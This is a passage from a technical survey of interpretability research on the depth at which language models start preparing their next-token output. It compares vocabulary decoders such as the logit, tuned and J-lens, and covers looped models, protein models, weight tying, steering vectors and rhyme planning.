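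With the logit lens, by contrast, most early-layer readouts are tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers. Most of the vocabulary lies outside the thousand most common tokens, so a garbled readout will usually be one of these rarer tokens.

### The same model on different tasks

For three-token answers such as *New York City*, the first, second and third tokens became Pythia's top-ranked prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that choosing the first token is harder because it sets the direction of the whole answer. But once *New* is in the input, a trained map may be able to predict *York* almost directly from it. The three averages also come from different sets of 409, 846 and 924 prompts, so differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap in depth. The gap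 between one-token facts and the first token of longer ones is even less reliable, because it disappeared for wrong answers.

On questions with a fixed set of options, the form of the answer is readable many layers before its content. The valid options usually reach the top ranks within the first half of Pythia's layers, but the choice between them comes later. On sentiment questions, the readout favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, whatever the right answer was.

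In Pythia, valid options filled all the top ranks at about the depth where patching began to change the kind of answer. Gupta and colleagues found the same in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but in Llama3-8B the options filled the top ranks later than that depth. The word "neutral" stayed near the top on sentiment questions even though it wasn't an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a valid one on multiple-choice questions. Such near-misses keep valid options from filling the top ranks even though the kind of answer is already set.

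The depth at which content is easiest to read also varies. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained a separate classifier or regression for each layer, without using the unembedding. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3b, properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two things were most readable in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies, such as seed to tree and egg to chicken, in layers 10 to 15. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and read the state at the last filler word, the same information was most readable in deeper layers than before.

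In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. Both peaks are in the first half of the stack, so the second is unlikely to mark the start of output preparation. The second peak is still evidence against the idea that a model builds its content in one continuous rise before preparing output. The peaks are clearest in what the attention and MLP blocks write, and the residual stream may keep the information through the dip between the peaks. Information from before the filler rises during that dip. Bogdan suggests that the model may be using wider context to update its first analysis, or that two hierarchies may run in parallel, but calls both ideas speculation.

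Above layer 40, the amount of this information in the attention writes also zigzags from one layer to the next. The same layers tended to be high or low in different experiments, which noise wouldn't produce. Successive changes in accuracy had an average correlation of −0.33, but that alone is little evidence of a real pattern, because pure noise around a steady level would give about −0.5. A boundary based on a single layer's writes could therefore shift by a layer or so for reasons unrelated to output.

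### Models that run the same layers several times

A looped model runs one block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Some also have a *prelude*, layers that run once before the loop, and a *coda*, layers that run once after it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares four looped models with ordinary ones.

| Model | Layers in prelude, loop and coda | Usual number of loops in training | Correlation with an ordinary model's attention pattern |
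|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 0.81 |

The paper tracks three signatures of the stages through each loop. The first is how widely attention spreads, measured as the entropy of the attention weights at a position divided by the maximum possible at that position. With four positions available to attend to, equal weights score 1, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.68, and attention to only one position scores 0. The second is the accuracy of a linear classifier applied to the state on multiple-choice science questions, and the third is the accuracy of the logit lens on the same questions.

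All three tend to follow the same course in every loop. Attention in each layer soon settles into a constant pattern, so each loop repeats the same sequence of patterns. Classifier accuracy is highest in the middle layers of the loop, and logit-lens accuracy rises towards its end. The main exception is Huginn, whose attention pattern doesn't resemble that of any ordinary model in the comparison. The paper attributes this to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which stops a few entries from growing very large. Removing such large entries from the retrofitted Llama also removed its resemblance to an ordinary model.

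For models with a prelude and coda, the correlations in the table overstate how closely each loop resembles a complete network, because the paper adds those layers to every loop before comparing it with the ordinary model. In the retrofitted Llama, 8 of the 14 layers in each comparison are outside the loop, as are 12 of the 18 in Parcae. The paper describes the retrofitted models as cycling only through the middle stages, with the prelude and coda handling the first and last. Ouro is the fairest test of whether every stage recurs, because all 24 of its layers are in the loop, and its correlation is lower.

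Ouro also differs in where it prepares its output. In the other looped models, the neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens tend to be in the coda, which runs once. Ouro has no coda, so these neurons are in the loop. After the final loop, the state goes straight to the last normalisation and W_U, so layer 24 has to leave it in output coordinates. Layer 24 has the same weights in every loop, so it also pushes the state towards output coordinates in earlier loops, when layer 1 comes next. The first layers of the next loop have to convert it back into a form that the middle layers can use.

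Within each later loop, logit-lens accuracy falls over the first layers and recovers towards the end. The paper calls this fall repeated "detokenization", after the first of the four proposed stages. The early layers convert the token the model has just read in the first loop, and apparently do much the same to a partly predicted token in later loops.

Ouro's training may add to the effect, because its loss is summed over the loops and so rewards a usable prediction at the end of each one. In the paper, small models trained with four loops and a loss on the final output only still developed a repeating cycle of attention. This shows that the attention stages don't depend on a loss at every loop, but not whether the state would also keep entering and leaving output coordinates without one.

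By the format criterion, Ouro has no single crossing from content to output. With four loops, its state approaches output coordinates four times and moves away three times. An ordinary model's architecture guarantees that its last layer is dedicated to output, but Ouro's architecture doesn't guarantee this for layer 24. What layer 24 writes in each of the first three loops becomes input to layer 1, and the stack doesn't reuse only what it writes in the fourth. A model with a coda can still cross once, because it can keep its state in a reusable form throughout the loops and convert it in the coda.

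Extra loops do not seem to make the prediction steadily more certain either. The paper found that the readout's entropy did not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next in any of the main models. In Huginn, the linear classifier's accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off, which suggests those loops improve the content instead.

The 48-layer version of Ouro has two sets of stages within a single loop. Its developers made it by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model and training further, and each half still matches the attention pattern of a complete Llama model. The depth of the stages can therefore reflect how developers built a network as well as what it computes.

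The stages can also move as a model runs. The states of Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settle into a fixed cycle, but Ouro's do not, and its attention stages drift when it runs for more loops than in training. A controlled experiment on small Parcae models supports a link between settling and stable stages. The researchers set a number, ρ, that controls how much of the state carries over to the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, only 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, of the original state carries over directly through four loops. With ρ = 1, all of it does, and the residual stream keeps growing. When the researchers ran the models for up to 128 loops, after training with at most 16, the stages stayed in place for ρ = 0.25 and drifted for ρ = 1.

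### Models with a vocabulary of amino acids

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids, so their vocabulary has only about 20 main tokens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in missing ones using the sequence on both sides.

The researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured how much later layers changed at other positions, much as Csordás and colleagues had done with text. In most model families, skipping a late layer had little effect, especially in larger models. The models that fill in missing amino acids also had a region of weak effects among their early layers. The division into layers that build reusable content and layers that refine the output therefore isn't limited to human language or next-token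 prediction.

With the tuned lens, the top-ranked amino acid often matched the final one from quite early layers, while KL divergence fell mostly in later layers. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer and that later layers mainly adjust confidence. However, the small vocabulary makes early agreement easier, a difficulty that also arises with determiners. A random guess is right about once in 20 times, compared with once in 50,257 for GPT-2, and always guessing a common amino acid does even better.

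The layers that most improve predictions can sit at different depths in different model families. One study decoded each layer with the model's own output head and used the resulting scores to predict the effects of mutations in 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the larger ProGen2 models, predictions improved little after about the first half of the layers. In ESM3, they hardly improved over the first 60% of layers, and most of the gains came after that.

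ESM3 can take both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input. Its vectors for the two were similar over the same 60% of layers, then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert both kinds of input into a common form, which delays the main computation. DPLM2 also handles both but has no such transition, perhaps because it started as a sequence-only model and has a single output head for both.

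### Do shared embedding and unembedding weights change the last layer?

Some models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which is called weight tying. The residual stream of a tied model starts in output coordinates, but it represents the token just read, not the next one. In the three-token model, the row of W_U for *Mars* is (0, 3). If that row is also the embedding, reading *Mars* puts (0, 3) in the residual stream, and the logit lens immediately gives *Mars* a probability of 0.84. The first layers have to move the state away from that row before the model can predict any other token, much as Ouro's first layers do at the start of a later loop.

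In the models Lad and colleagues tested, attention writes shrink relative to MLP writes with depth, but in GPT-2 they grow again at the very end. The researchers speculate that GPT-2's tied weights force the input and output spaces to look alike, which brings attention back into use. GPT-2 also tolerates a swap of its last two layers much better than Pythia, which has separate matrices for its input and output embeddings. But tying isn't the only difference between the two families. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and may make it more redundant, and Pythia runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel.

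Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, made a closer comparison using tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, which share an architecture but differ somewhat in training data. They fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, then measured the average cosine similarity between the mapped and tied vectors for the same token. It was 0.719 for the untied output matrix and 0.525 for the untied input matrix, so the tied matrix looks more like an output matrix than an input matrix.

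The likely cause is the output side's greater influence early in training, when it supplied about 70% of the learning signal to the shared matrix. Multiplying the input side's signal by five moved the matrix only slightly in the expected direction. Its similarity to the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to the input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222. These figures come from single runs, early in training.

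Tying the embeddings most clearly affects the earliest layers. At the input, the tuned lens's KL divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. Tying can therefore make the output look less predictable in early layers, which matters when comparing tuned-lens depths across models. This result isn't evidence that the models differ at the last layer. Swapping the last two layers in both OLMo models would test for that difference more directly.

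Tying can also confound comparisons between small and large models. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models have tied weights up to 4 billion parameters but not at 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the tied models, whereas larger Llama 3 models have separate matrices. Bogdan's small and large Llama models therefore probably differ in tying as well as size. The larger one had also been trained to follow instructions. Any of these differences could contribute to the second peak.

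### Stating the boundary for a token and a task

Some facts about depth apply to a whole network. Its prediction neurons are in particular layers, and in an ordinary transformer the last layer can contribute only to the current output. These facts limit where a model can prepare its output, but they don't show where it starts doing so for a particular token.

The depth at which output preparation begins is better reported for a specific kind of token and task, along with the criterion and decoder used. For example, in Llama3-8B, the tuned lens first ranks the model's final prediction top at about layer 20 of 32 for content words in Wikipedia text. A range of depths is more informative than an average, since the depth may differ by a few layers between determiners, while the answer to a hard question may remain unsettled until the last layer. For a looped model, the report must also specify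 the loop, because the output of layer 24 in Ouro returns to layer 1 three times before it goes to the unembedding.

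## Whether vocabulary decoders can locate the boundary

Many of the proposed starting depths for output preparation come from vocabulary decoders, which may be bound to find outputs wherever researchers apply them. The objection has three premises:

1. A vocabulary decoder can describe a state only in output tokens.
2. When a state holds content that has no token of its own, the decoder gives noise or the nearest word.
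3. A decoder trained to match the model's output ranks the coming word first as soon as the state contains enough information to guess it.

If the premises hold, the model may start preparing the next word at a different depth from the one where the word appears in a readout. A layer that the decoder cannot read may still contain information.

### One computation, several readouts

A toy case shows how much the decoder alone can matter. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and normalisation plays no part. The first entry is +1 if the text is about Mars and −1 if it is about Neptune, and the unembedding gives it zero weight. The second is the logit of *red* minus the logit of *blue*.

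After layer 1, a prompt about the colour of Mars has the state (1, 0), which encodes the planet and nothing else. Layer 2 multiplies the first entry by 4 and adds the result to the second, which gives (1, 4). The final probability of *red* is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. The table shows what different decoders give for the state after layer 1.

| Decoder | Probability of *red* after layer 1 |
|---|---|
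| Logit lens | 50% |
| Trained map with a full matrix | 98% |
| Trained map that only rescales and shifts each entry | 50% |
| J-lens, if every prompt in its average asks about colour | 98% |
| J-lens, if one prompt in ten asks about colour | 60% |

The full trained map learns to do what layer 2 does, so it gives the final answer one layer early. A map that adjusts each entry separately can't move information from the planet entry to the colour entry, so it does no better than the logit lens if Mars and Neptune are equally common in its training text.

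The J-lens has the same problem, because the Jacobian of layer 2 contains the same factor of 4. Averaging over prompts weakens that factor only if the model uses the planet entry for something else in most texts. If content nearly always leads to the same word, the J-lens will label it with that word.

Output preparation starts at layer 2 in this model by the format criterion, and the logit lens correctly places it there. But the lens would also give 50% for the state (0, 0), so its readout can't distinguish a model that has identified Mars from one that hasn't identified anything.

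### Three lenses on the same states in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on the same states. One prompt requires Claude to identify Mars before it can give the planet's colour. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from layer 38 on. The J-lens showed *color* in the early workspace layers, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also showed *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

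*Mars* did appear in some of the tuned lens's readouts, at lower ranks. The researchers think the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind at every layer. For example, on a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence, while the J-lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts.

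The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate how the lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often they fail. A larger test used six sets of prompts that each require a known concept found in neither the input nor the predicted output. A lens counts as recovering the concept if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The score combines the results for many values of k, and a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

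The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token would do little to make it show anything else.

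This is good evidence that a decoder trained on the output tends to skip ahead to it. But every concept in the test was a single-token word, so the test can't show what happens to content without a single-token name. The test also counts a concept as found if a lens finds it at any layer, so a high score doesn't mean that the lens finds it at the right depth.

The lenses ranked differently when predicting the model's own next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens. The researchers count this in the J-lens's favour, since they did not build it to anticipate the output. But it weakens the case for their late boundary, which relies on the steep rise in the J-lens's next-token accuracy. A better predictor would be more accurate in the layers below, and the rise could look earlier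 or more gradual.

The J-lens may also mix concepts with upcoming words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) shows mathematically that the lens's readout approximates an average over the outputs the model is likely to produce later. It reports that splitting this average into predictions for the next few tokens and a sparse set of concepts makes the lens much better at finding the right intermediate. The top-ranked word in an ordinary J-lens readout therefore depends partly on how the lens weights near and distant outputs.

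### A constant that looks like a prediction

Below about layer 33, the tuned lens's vectors for individual tokens point in almost the same direction as the logit lens's, with a cosine of about 0.9, yet the two lenses give very different readouts. Removing the constant vector that the tuned lens adds at each layer nearly eliminated this difference. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore comes from a vector that is the same for every input.

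In the toy model, a lens can be right most of the time even when the state it decodes contains no information about the prompt. Before layer 1, every prompt has the state (0, 0), so the lens must give the same output for all of them. If nine in ten training prompts are about Mars, the best constant output gives *red* a probability of 89% on every prompt, including those about Neptune.

This may help explain the guesses of very common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found in the lowest layers of four open models. If the tuned lens works the same way in those models as in Claude, the guesses come mostly from the lens. Repeating their analysis without the constant would test this.

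In the last few layers, all three lenses give nearly identical readouts. This agreement is partly by construction, because all three formulas come close to the model's own output there. Between layers 38 and 58, however, the choice of lens can determine whether the top word is *color*, *red* or a meaningless fragment.

The text used to fit a lens also matters. *Sparse Readout Prism* found that lenses fitted on English and Chinese text decoded the same hidden state into different languages. The method splits the unembedding matrix into features using only the model's weights, and the same feature dominated under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The two lenses evidently decoded the same content into words from different languages. The English words in Llama 2's readouts may likewise depend on the lens.

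### Content that no single token names

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B has to infer *black hole* before it can answer *event horizon*. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks *black* eighth, but that token alone could also be the start of *black coffee*.

Their method, Concept Lens, uses such fragments to generate candidate phrases. The model then reads each phrase in a neutral sentence, which yields a vector that the method compares with the original state. Gong and colleagues tested it on five models with 2,400 prompts, each referring to a multi-token concept only indirectly. Starting from J-lens fragments, the method ranked the concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer for 37% of the prompts on average. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the concept reached the top ten for 80 to 99%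 of prompts, depending on the model and the lens.

Most failures came from never proposing the phrase, even though the states usually matched it. But the comparison still uses the J-lens's Jacobian, so it can find only content that affects later outputs in a roughly consistent way.

The Anthropic researchers tried another remedy, called a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, then averaged the states just before that word would appear. The resulting vectors decode *photosynthesis* and *blackmail*, where the J-lens gives only *phot* and *black*. But the template lens learns from places where the word comes next, and it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, a weakness it shares with the tuned lens.

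Content can also be missing from the readout even when a token exists for it. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines all had about the same width, which requires keeping track of how many characters a line contains. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, but almost no number tokens appeared in the J-lens readouts. Swapping the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties did not move the line break.

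When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same swap changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across eleven passages. The character count helps determine whether the next token is a line break, so using it is output preparation in the ordinary sense, but a researcher who relied on the J-lens would have missed this use.

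The result was similar for grammar. When a passage called for an adjective, Claude continued it with "unacceptable", but neither *adjective* nor *adj* appeared in the readouts over the passage. *Adjective* appeared only when the question was about the part of speech. This case is less clear because a lens could show that an adjective is coming by ranking several adjectives highly, without showing the word *adjective*.

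### Unreadable early layers

In about the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* tests whether a better decoder finds more. Except in the smallest models tested, its modified lens placed the right intermediate concept in the top ten more often than the J-lens did, both across all layers and across the first half. The advantage grew with model size. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also reports that pruning the J-lens revealed some concepts at earlier layers in Qwen3-8B.

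At least some of the apparent emptiness therefore comes from the decoder. It is unclear how much, because the first half of the layers extends well past the depth where the workspace begins in Claude, so the gains could come mainly from layers that the J-lens already partly decodes.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looks for early-layer vectors that change a model's answers even though the logit lens can't decode those answers. The study covers 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the state at the last token over prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average over prompts without examples, and added the difference to new prompts.

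These vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could read answers only in layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked, but the correct answer almost never appeared in the lens's top ten at any layer. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than the answer. An instruction such as "give the opposite" does not correspond to a single token, so we would expect a vocabulary decoder to fail on it.

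The gap between steering and decoding is probably smaller than these figures suggest. For most tasks, Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but counted decoding as successful only if the lens found the answer's first token at the current position. A model that starts with *the* or a line break can pass the first test and fail the second. The main comparison also applied the lens to prompts without the added vector, where the model may not have been about to give the answer.

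Nadaf also read the states after adding the vectors. In Llama and Gemma, the readouts for those tasks barely changed, although the steering worked. But the readout after the last layer is the model's own next-token distribution, so the answer should appear there if it is the next token. These models may therefore have produced the answer a few tokens later.

A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps. This lens rescales and shifts each entry separately, so it can fail where a full matrix succeeds, as the toy case shows. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of ten cases, with a control task to rule out shortcuts. In those five, the information was present in a form that a linear decoder misses. The other five are the best candidates for content that affects the answer but can't be decoded, although a stronger decoder might still find it.

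### How much of a state the readout covers

In Claude's workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time. Approximating each state by a weighted sum of that many vectors never explained more than 10% of the variation between states, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

The lens may still capture the remaining 90%. The J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary typically span the entire residual stream, so the complete list of scores reflects nearly everything in the state. Most of the loss comes from looking only at the top few words. The early layers are an exception because their vectors span few dimensions.

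Fedzechkina and colleagues found much the same at the end of the network, when they trained classifiers on the final logits for yes-or-no questions about pictures. A classifier given the top two logits, usually those for "yes" and "no", identified the colour of the object in the question only 14% of the time, against 12% by chance. Given the top 30 to 40 logits, it was right 60 to 84% of the time. Classifiers also did better than chance at identifying properties that the question had not mentioned.

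The final logits are part of output preparation, but they still carry information about the picture. Similarly, Claude's last layers may still carry information about *orange* after the next token ranks first in the readout.

A small share of the variance can matter a great deal if later layers respond strongly to it. Researchers have to change the directions a lens picks out to find out whether they matter.

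### What swapping lens directions shows

The main reply to the objection is that swapping one word's direction for another's changes the model's answer as expected, so the decoder must have found something the model uses.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports this with 50 two-step questions. Replacing the unspoken intermediate's J-lens vector with that of another intermediate moved the answer matching the replacement to first place in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. Removing an intermediate's J-lens direction also changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The removal result is partly expected, because the J-lens is built from effects on the output.

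In a further experiment, the researchers derived a direction for an intermediate such as *China* without using the J-lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this direction into a part made up of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the J-lens part was also held at its original value. For these questions, the decoder captured most of what the later layers use.

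That is strong evidence against the view that readouts are only artefacts, but much weaker evidence about where output preparation begins. In the toy model, the state after layer 1 contains only the planet, yet changing the planet entry from +1 to −1 there turns a 98% probability of *red* into a 98% probability of *blue*.

Successful interventions on some directions also don't show that the model uses every word in a readout. In another experiment, Claude read passages in various languages, and the researchers swapped the vector for each passage's language with the vector for a different one. After a swap from Spanish to French, Claude answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

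*Spanish* appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks. When Claude continued the text, the readable word evidently played little part in choosing the next token, and something outside the swapped direction kept the output in Spanish. Here the decoder finds the right content but misses the activity that prepares the output, which is the reverse of the error in the toy case.

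Interventions are more useful for locating the boundary when they compare two kinds of content at several depths. In Claude, swapping an intermediate result takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which shows the order of the steps without relying on which word ranks first. The directions to swap still come from the lens, except where researchers build them from average states, as they did for the three-step arithmetic problem.

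### Rhymes planned before the line is written

A planned rhyme, such as *fight* in Claude's couplet about the soldier, is hard to place on either side of the boundary. At the start of the second line, the next token is "Prepared", so *fight* is content there and becomes output preparation only when the model reaches the end of the line. A boundary given only as a depth can't describe this change, because it happens between positions in the text and may involve the same layers at both.

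The result also depends on the decoder. The tuned lens returned whitespace on the poetry prompt because it predicts only the next token, so it missed the rhyme that the J-lens found. A trained decoder can also report a rhyme that the model has not planned, because the first line ends in *night* and the decoder can infer an "-ight" rhyme from that word alone.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two definitions. A state is compatible with planning if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing it with the state from a run with a different target rhyme redirects the line towards that rhyme. Only the second definition requires the model to use the information.

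Even a causally active plan could be either content or an output stored early. *What's the plan?* (2026) offers a way to tell these apart by distinguishing forward planning, where changing the plan changes the rhyme, from backward planning, where it also changes the words before the rhyme. To test for backward planning, the researchers steer a model towards a new rhyme and let it write the line. They then remove the last word and the context that set the rhyme, and have the model fill in the ending. If the plan shaped the earlier words, the model should produce the planned rhyme more often than it does from other lines.

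A plan that affects only the last word is dedicated to a single later output, so it looks like output preparation done several positions in advance. If the plan also shapes the words in between, it has other uses.

The results so far favour the first description for mid-sized models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering rhyme features changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words in between didn't fit the new rhyme any better. A steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the words it wrote while steered. Without steering, models given the new words returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Claude's change from "coming fight" to "morning light" does suggest backward planning, but this evidence comes from a single couplet.

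Smaller models may not plan rhymes at all. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) intervened at the line break in open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and this had no effect on the intended rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. The interventions almost always changed the next token, but their effect had disappeared six words later. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they reach it. It also acknowledges that a plan could exist in a distributed or abstract form that its decoder can't find, which is the general objection to vocabulary decoders. The intervention has the same limitation because it used directions from that decoder.

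### The proposed boundaries compared

The table lists the main cases and how much each estimate depends on the unembedding. The objection applies most directly to those that depend on it completely. The others have other weaknesses, such as small samples or information moving between positions.

| Case | Proposed start of output preparation | Criterion met | Dependence on the unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
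| Logit lens on GPT-2 (nostalgebraist) | About the first layer, if plausible wrong tokens count | Format, loosely | Complete |
| Logit lens on correct answers (Billa) | 70 to 80% of the depth | Format | Complete |
| Tuned lens on the same kinds of prompt (Billa) | 2 to 5 layers before the logit lens | Readability | Complete, after a trained map |
| Four-stage hypothesis (Lad and colleagues) | About the midpoint | Format | High, because deletion alone shows no boundary there |
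| Effects of skipped layers on later tokens (Csordás and colleagues) | About the midpoint | Dedication, in part | None |
| Prediction neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | About the midpoint | Format | Complete |
| Entropy neurons (Stolfo and colleagues) | The last layer, for the neurons found there | Dedication | Needed only to identify the neurons |
| Motor layers in Claude | About 92% of the depth | Readability | High, through the J-lens |
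| Removal of *France* in Claude | Somewhere between 75 and 92% of the depth | None fully, but the word becomes less likely | High, through the J-lens |
| English word before the Chinese one (Wendler and colleagues) | The last eighth of the layers | Format | Complete |
| Translation patching (Dumas and colleagues) | Layer 12 of 32, if the choice of language counts | None tested, but the answer changes | None |
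| Vector directions and predictions (Haim and McNamee) | About two thirds of the depth | Readability | Only through the model's real output |
| Usefulness of layers for other tasks (Skean and colleagues) | After the middle, at no definite layer | None directly | None |
| Skipped layers in protein models (Siji and colleagues) | Late layers, varying by model family | Dedication, in part | None |
| Looped model Ouro | The end of every loop | Format | Complete |
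| Planned rhyme in Claude | Several words before the rhyme, if a plan counts | Readability, but not dedication | High, through the J-lens |
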